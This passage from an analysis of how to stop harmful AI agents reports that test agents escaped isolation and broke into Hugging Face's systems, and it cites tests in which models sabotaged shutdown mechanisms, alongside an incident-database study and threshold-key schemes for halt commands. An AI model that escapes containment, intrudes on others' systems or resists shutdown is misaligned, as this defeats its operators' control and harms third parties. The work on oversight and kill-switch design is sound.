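Anyone who can write text that an agent will read, such as a website's owner, a customer writing a review or the sender of an email, may therefore be able to halt it wrongly without a password or stolen key. Developers can teach agents to ignore such signals, but malicious agents can use the same defense, and the signals worked much less well on agents instructed to disregard them. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* treats these signals as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for instructing agents.

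### Hugging Face stops an intruder

A website can also block an agent from its systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Perez recounts that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company's security team, with help from its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its agents until days later.

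Hugging Face did not know which company to ask to revoke a token or cut off a model, but it needed only control of its own systems to shut the agent out. If it had blocked legitimate visitors by mistake, only its own service would have been affected. However, a company that shuts out an agent protects only itself. The agent may still be running and can try somewhere else, so the operator also has to stop it at the source. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing such models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

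The law on blocking unwanted automated visitors is unsettled. Perez expects disputes about AI agents to start from earlier cases about programs that collect data from websites. After eBay's technical barriers failed to keep out one such program, a court ordered the program's operator to stay away. LinkedIn blocked another company, hiQ, which won a preliminary court order against the block, but more than five years after the dispute began, a court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on such data collection. Blocking an intruder during a break-in is presumably much easier to defend.

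### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

The possible abuses of all these switches have to be weighed against how often nothing stops a harmful system. Perez studied this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of alleged harms and near misses involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

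Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or about 80 percent. An action counted as a stop only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a product afterward did not count. For example, a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but this was too late to count as a stop.

In the 241 incidents where the system was stopped, the most common cause was a private company's decision (76), followed by government orders (58) and court orders (41). Platforms and cloud providers, which control many of the switches discussed in this section, stopped the system in 34 incidents, and an automatic cutoff inside the system did so in 32.

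The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez settled most disagreements with rules written in advance, and personally decided those involving agents or physical harm. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed, and changed the classification in five. Both models can therefore make the same mistake, but not often enough to account for the gap between 972 and 241.

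The reasons for missed stops are less certain. In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. Perez found that 506 of the other 632 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. That split depends heavily on Perez's decision to count deepfakes and other AI-generated content as legal gaps, even though screening such content reliably is also technically difficult.

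Agents, which Perez defines broadly enough to include self-driving cars and patrol robots, were stopped in 32 percent of their 120 incidents, compared with 18 percent for systems that did not act autonomously. Where a stop was possible but absent, agents usually lacked the technology for one. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, so the study gives little evidence about the kind of agent that tokens and gateways control.

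Deliberate resistance to being stopped was also rare, appearing in two of the 1,213 incidents. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Stanford Law School mentions tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often current agents will resist, because experimenters design such tests to provoke the behavior and Perez's record ends before the Hugging Face intrusion.

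The database also contains only reported incidents. An operator who halts an agent before it does any damage often has nothing to report, so the true share of successful stops is probably higher than 20 percent. False stops are likely to be missing too, because the database records harm from AI systems, and when someone wrongly halts a healthy agent, the harm comes from the stop. Perez's figures therefore show that missed stops are common among reported incidents, but not whether they do more damage than false stops.

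Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop mechanism at every point where an agentic system can be halted. That duty would have given the hotel chain several chances to stop its ordering agent.

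## Sharing the authority to stop among several key holders

If an operator can halt an agent from a console, anyone who steals the console login can halt it too. Some office tools therefore require a second administrator to approve drastic actions, but their own software enforces that rule, so an intruder who takes over the software can remove it. A threshold scheme builds the rule into the cryptographic key that signs the command. In a *t*-of-*n* scheme, any *t* of the *n* key holders can sign a command together, but fewer than *t* cannot. If agents obey a halt command only when it is signed with that key, controlling the console is not enough to halt them.

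### Splitting a secret

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key. Suppose the key is the number 12, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 12 + 5*x*, which meets the vertical axis at 12. The three holders each receive one of the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27.

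Holders 1 and 3 can work out the key together. The line between their points rises from 17 to 27 in two steps, or 5 per step, so one step back from 17 gives the key, 12. Holder 1 cannot find it alone, because lines through a single point can meet the axis anywhere. Real schemes use numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around on a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key's size. To require three holders, the scheme replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine. In general, a *t*-of-*n* scheme uses a polynomial of degree *t* − 1.

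A key split among several holders is most vulnerable when they use it, because they have to combine their shares on a computer. Whoever controls that computer then has the whole key and no longer needs the holders.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures let several holders sign jointly without assembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method, in which each holder uses a share of the key to compute part of the signature.

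A Schnorr signature is essentially a random number added to the product of the key and a second number, which depends on the message. Suppose that second number is 2, so the key has to contribute 12 × 2 = 24. Holders 1 and 3 first work out the weights their shares carry when the two of them act together, which are 1.5 and −0.5 because 1.5 × 17 − 0.5 × 27 = 12. Holder 1 contributes 1.5 × 17 × 2 = 51, and holder 3 contributes −0.5 × 27 × 2 = −27. These add up to 24, although neither holder has seen the number 12. Each holder also adds fresh random numbers to hide their share.

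A coordinator chooses the signers, sends them the message and adds up their contributions. The combined signature passes the same check as one person's signature, so an agent that receives a halt command needs only one public key and doesn't have to know who the holders are. But the signature doesn't reveal which holders signed, so the group has to keep its own record if it wants to hold them accountable.

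A trusted dealer who creates the key and hands out the shares sees the whole key, but the holders can instead generate their shares jointly so that the whole key never exists in one place. FROST stalls if one of the chosen signers refuses to take part or sends a faulty contribution. The coordinator can identify a faulty contribution and start again with other signers, but that takes time in an emergency.

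### How many holders to require

Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, whether by theft, bribery or a scam, and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when needed. If *n* holders independently face a problem that has probability *p*, the chance that it affects at least *k* of them is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*,

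where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. Attackers can misuse the key once they have compromised *t* holders, so *k* is *t* and *p* is 0.05. The group cannot act once *n* − *t* + 1 holders are unavailable, and *p* is then 0.10. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of misuse is 10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.12 percent.

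| Rule | Attackers can misuse the key | Holders cannot act when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |

The 3-of-5 rule leads to less misuse and fewer missed emergencies than a single key. Requiring all three of three holders to agree makes misuse rarer still, but leaves more than a quarter of emergencies unanswered. If attacks and emergencies are equally common, requiring all three is better than the 3-of-5 rule only when a misused stop does more than about 250 times as much harm as a missed one, and letting any one of five holders act is better only when a missed stop does at least 26 times as much harm as a misused one.

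A compromised holder can also refuse to sign. If the attackers want to prevent a stop, the chance that any given holder fails to help rises from 10 to 14.5 percent, and the chance that a 3-of-5 group cannot act rises from 0.86 to about 2.4 percent.

These figures depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that a flaw in shared software exposes all five keys together. The chance of misuse under the 3-of-5 rule then rises to about 1.1 percent, nearly ten times as high, and adding holders cannot bring it below 1 percent while they all use that software.

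If three of five key holders work for one company, a manager can put pressure on all three, and a break-in there may expose all three keys. A court can compel every holder in its jurisdiction. Five holders in one office may therefore be little safer than a single key. Spreading them across five countries makes them more independent, but at least one will probably be asleep whenever the group needs to act.

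### The root key of the domain name system

DNSSEC, an extension of the domain name system (DNS), lets computers check that the numerical address they receive for a website is genuine. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, and the root key, formally the root zone key signing key (KSK), is at the top. ICANN (2026), the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and numbers, describes this key as the core of the "trust anchor." It needs protection against both misuse and unavailability. Someone who stole it could help forge answers for any address. If nobody could use it, its signatures would expire and computers that check them would start rejecting genuine answers.

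The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), written for the part of ICANN that manages the key, requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate a device. The officers must come from separate organizations, and none may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. On the assumptions in the table, a 3-of-7 rule gives a 0.38 percent chance of misuse and a 0.02 percent chance that the officers cannot act.

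The officers normally meet every quarter for a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure for using the key. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings the physical key to a safe deposit box, which gives access to the signing credentials. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) lists a ceremony administrator who runs the event, safe security controllers who are in charge of the safes, and witnesses from inside and outside the organization. The officers' cards go into the device one at a time. Staff confirm that the signing request is the one Verisign sent, and the device signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. IANA publishes the script and streams the ceremony live.

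Every officer's card has the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy. The protection comes from the safes, the separate officers and the people watching, so a secret PIN would add little protection, and someone might forget it.

Seven other people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five can restore it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share, so IANA can discover a lost share while enough others remain.

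The officers cannot use the root key from home, but ICANN's staff could in principle use it without them. If too few officers can attend and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film themselves and drill open the safe deposit boxes. The quorum mainly prevents secret use, because drilling leaves visible damage that staff would have to justify. IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without an exception, which is good evidence that staff follow the procedure, though an audit cannot show how the officers would respond if someone tried to misuse the key.

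### The safe that would not open

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance could not open one of the safes. One of the safe's security mechanisms had failed, but the key was not at risk, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). Kim Davies, who runs IANA, considered moving the ceremony to the replica site in Virginia (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). After talking to the key holders, IANA chose to repair the safe instead (Davies, *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). The work began on Friday, February 14, and took more than a day. Davies then announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that the safe was open, a new lock was being installed and the ceremony would start about three days late.

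The quorum did not help because all seven officers depended on the same safe, and even together they could not have signed anything without it. A three-day delay is tolerable for a key used to sign three months' work in advance, but it could be disastrous for a key that authorizes an emergency stop.

Two months later, the coronavirus pandemic kept officers from traveling, and ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few could meet (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*). The model above puts the chance that a 3-of-7 group cannot act at one in several thousand, but it assumes that the officers' absences are unrelated.

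Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that at the ceremony on April 23, staff stood in for four key holders who had sent in the keys to their safe deposit boxes. The staff also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, because nobody knew when the key holders could next meet. The Register (2020) reports that ICANN had considered drilling out three of the boxes. The modified ceremony kept the DNS secure, but everyone in the room that day worked for the organization that the quorum is supposed to check. The key holders' consent and the advance announcement made that easier to accept.

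The key holders could also sign a halt order in advance and keep it in a safe, where it would be ready within minutes without a quorum. But anyone who could open the safe could then send the order alone, so the group would lose much of the protection of shared authority.

### Changing the root key

Replacing a key that computers all over the world trust takes far longer than holding a ceremony. ICANN planned to change the root key for the first time in October 2017, but postponed the change by a year after data suggested that some computers did not yet have the new key. The next change was supposed to follow three years later, but the pandemic disrupted this plan, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026). Then IANA had to retire a key it had created in 2023, because the manufacturer was ending support for the devices that held it.

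IANA created the current key in 2024 and first published it in the root zone in January 2025. It took over from the old key on October 11, 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption, but it did find an administrator whose mail servers had stopped resolving signed addresses and a router whose software had only the old key. ICANN will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

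That long overlap was safe because nobody had stolen the old key. If a thief had the key that halts AI agents, its rightful holders would want to replace it within hours. Every agent that missed the update would keep obeying the thief and ignore genuine commands signed with the new key.

### The cryptographers' lost key

In the fall of 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election for seven posts, including president, using Helios, a voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. This 3-of-3 rule was meant to keep any two trustees from conspiring to rig the count or read individual votes.

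One trustee permanently lost his part of the key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in an announcement reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), and said that nobody could recover the result of the vote. After a month of voting, the members had to vote again, according to heise online's *WTF*.

CyberMaterial's *cryptographers void election after key loss* reports that future elections will need only two of the three parts. Under the table's assumptions, this cuts the chance that the trustees cannot act from 27 percent to 2.8 percent, but raises the chance of misuse from 0.01 percent to 0.7 percent. That seems a good trade for an election among colleagues. The original rule was also defensible, because the association could repeat the vote but could never make exposed ballots secret again.

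An emergency stop has no such second chance. Losing part of the key is also worse than having a holder asleep at 3 a.m., because the loss is permanent. If resuming requires the same key, the loss could leave everything halted indefinitely.

### Bybit's misleading display

In 2025, attackers stole funds from a wallet at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, even though a quorum of several people had to approve each transfer. No signer lost a key or acted dishonestly. The attackers tampered with the web interface the signers used, so that it displayed a routine transfer while the actual transaction handed over control of the wallet. The signers approved it, and the attackers emptied the wallet.

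In the formula, each holder is a separate check, so the chance of misuse falls steeply with each additional signature. Bybit's signers all looked at the same false display, so together they provided little more than one check. A fourth or fifth signer using that display would probably have approved the transaction too.

Threshold signatures do not solve this problem. In FROST, the key holders sign whatever message the coordinator sends, and Connolly and colleagues leave it to each application to check that the message is acceptable. A compromised coordinator could show the key holders an order to halt one agent while asking them to sign an order to halt every agent.

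The holders can protect themselves by decoding the order on separate devices running different software and comparing the results by phone. This is much easier when the order is short and in a fixed format, because people can check "halt agent 4417 for one hour" at a glance, but not a page of code.

### Arbitrum's emergency freeze

Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Its users normally vote on changes, but a Security Council can act without a vote in an emergency. In April 2026, a thief who had robbed the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO was holding some of the proceeds on Arbitrum. The council froze 30,766 ETH, worth more than $71 million, with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

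Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council temporarily replaced a core piece of the network's software with a version that could impersonate the sender of a transaction. The council then sent the money from the thief's address to one from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it, and restored the original software. Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction, and the council verified it before signing. That check is essential when signers approve somebody else's code, as Bybit's signers did.

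Most replies on Arbitrum's forum supported the freeze, but several supporters objected to how the council's power works. One pointed out that the council had moved money without the user's consent. Another, Robby Greenfield, noted that the same method could impersonate any address using that part of the network, and that nothing prevented the council from adding it again for another purpose. Others asked who may request a freeze, whether the authorities had requested this one, and why the council had published no criteria for acting. Rozenshtein later made much the same complaint about the US government's order against Anthropic's models.

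The council's supporters answered that a full vote would have given the thief time to move the money. Greenfield accepted this and compared the case with Aave, a lending service affected by the same theft, whose users could not vote quickly enough to limit the damage. Another commenter praised the council for acting within a narrow scope, which it did on this occasion, although its power is very broad.

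Greenfield gives the council's quorum as nine of twelve. If the members are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that attackers control nine is about one in 2.7 billion. That figure is not believable, because a court order, a flaw in a common signing device or a deceptive transaction could affect many members at once. Four absent or unwilling members can also block the council, which happens about 2.6 percent of the time on the same assumptions as before.

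More important, a high quorum doesn't restrict what the council can do once enough members agree, so nine honest members could still freeze the wrong account. Arbitrum could instead build in a permanent function that freezes one address at a time, with each freeze expiring after a few days unless users vote to extend it. The council would then not need to rewrite core software in an emergency, but it would have to anticipate what kinds of emergency might occur.

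### The time a quorum takes

The Defiant dates the theft to the weekend and the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, April 20, so at least 23 hours passed. (Arbitrum's post gives the same time on April 21, perhaps because it was already the 21st in Europe.) The council also had to identify the thief's money and prepare the code in that time, and Arbitrum's post does not give the time spent collecting signatures, so one commenter asked for a full timeline.

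As a simple model of the delay, suppose each holder takes 10 minutes on average to respond, and a holder who has not yet responded is equally likely to do so in each minute. The first of five holders then responds after 2 minutes on average, and the third after about 8. A 9-of-12 group needs about 13 minutes, and a 3-of-3 group about 18, because it must wait for its slowest member. The holders then need time to examine the evidence, and they may disagree.

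If the harm doubles every three minutes, waiting six minutes for two more holders makes it four times as large. Spreading the signal to the agents adds further delay. Ordinary key ceremonies are slower still. IANA's policy requires only that the organization be able to hold one at 30 days' notice.

### Separate rules for pausing and resuming

One way to avoid the delay is to require fewer people for a short pause than for a long one. Suppose any one of five holders can halt a service for 30 minutes, but three must agree to extend the halt. An attacker with one key can then halt the service for only 30 minutes.

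Suppose a halt costs $100,000 an hour and it takes 24 hours to undo one that attackers have imposed without a time limit. The following table assumes that each holder has a 5 percent chance of being compromised and that attackers use every key they get.

| Rule | Expected loss from misuse | Average wait for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can halt indefinitely | $543,000 | 2 minutes |
| Three of five must agree | $2,800 | 8 minutes |
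| Any one can pause for 30 minutes, three can extend | $15,300 | 2 minutes |

Misuse causes about $12,500 more in losses under the combined rule than under the plain 3-of-5 rule, but the combined rule halts the service about 6 minutes sooner. This tradeoff is well worthwhile if the service could do serious damage in those minutes.

The $15,300 figure applies only if each holder can pause just once. Without that limit, an attacker with one key could order a new pause every 30 minutes and keep the service down all day. A holder who has used the power should get it back only when a quorum agrees. The holder should also have to explain the pause afterward, which would discourage careless use without punishing honest mistakes.

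The pause has to last long enough for the other holders to respond. In the model above, about 14 percent of 10-minute pauses would end before two of the other four holders had answered. With a 30-minute pause, that chance falls to 0.05 percent. The chance would be much higher at night or during a network outage, so the pause might need to last several hours.

When a pause expires, the service can either resume automatically (fail open) or stay halted until a quorum of key holders restarts it (fail closed). If it resumes automatically, an attacker can defeat a correct stop by keeping the other holders from communicating until the pause expires. If it stays halted, an attacker with one key can cause a long outage by pausing the service and then blocking the other holders' communication. Automatic resumption suits a hospital's scheduling system, but an agent that has been breaking into other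 companies' computers should stay off until people decide to restart it.

Restarting such an agent is more dangerous than pausing it, so it makes sense to require more key holders for a restart. If four of five must approve, attackers need four keys to restart the agent, but any two holders can keep it off. Requiring all five would repeat the cryptographers' mistake. Only the network's governance can release the money that the Arbitrum council froze. This lets others review the council's judgment, but an owner whose money the council had frozen by mistake would have to wait for a vote.
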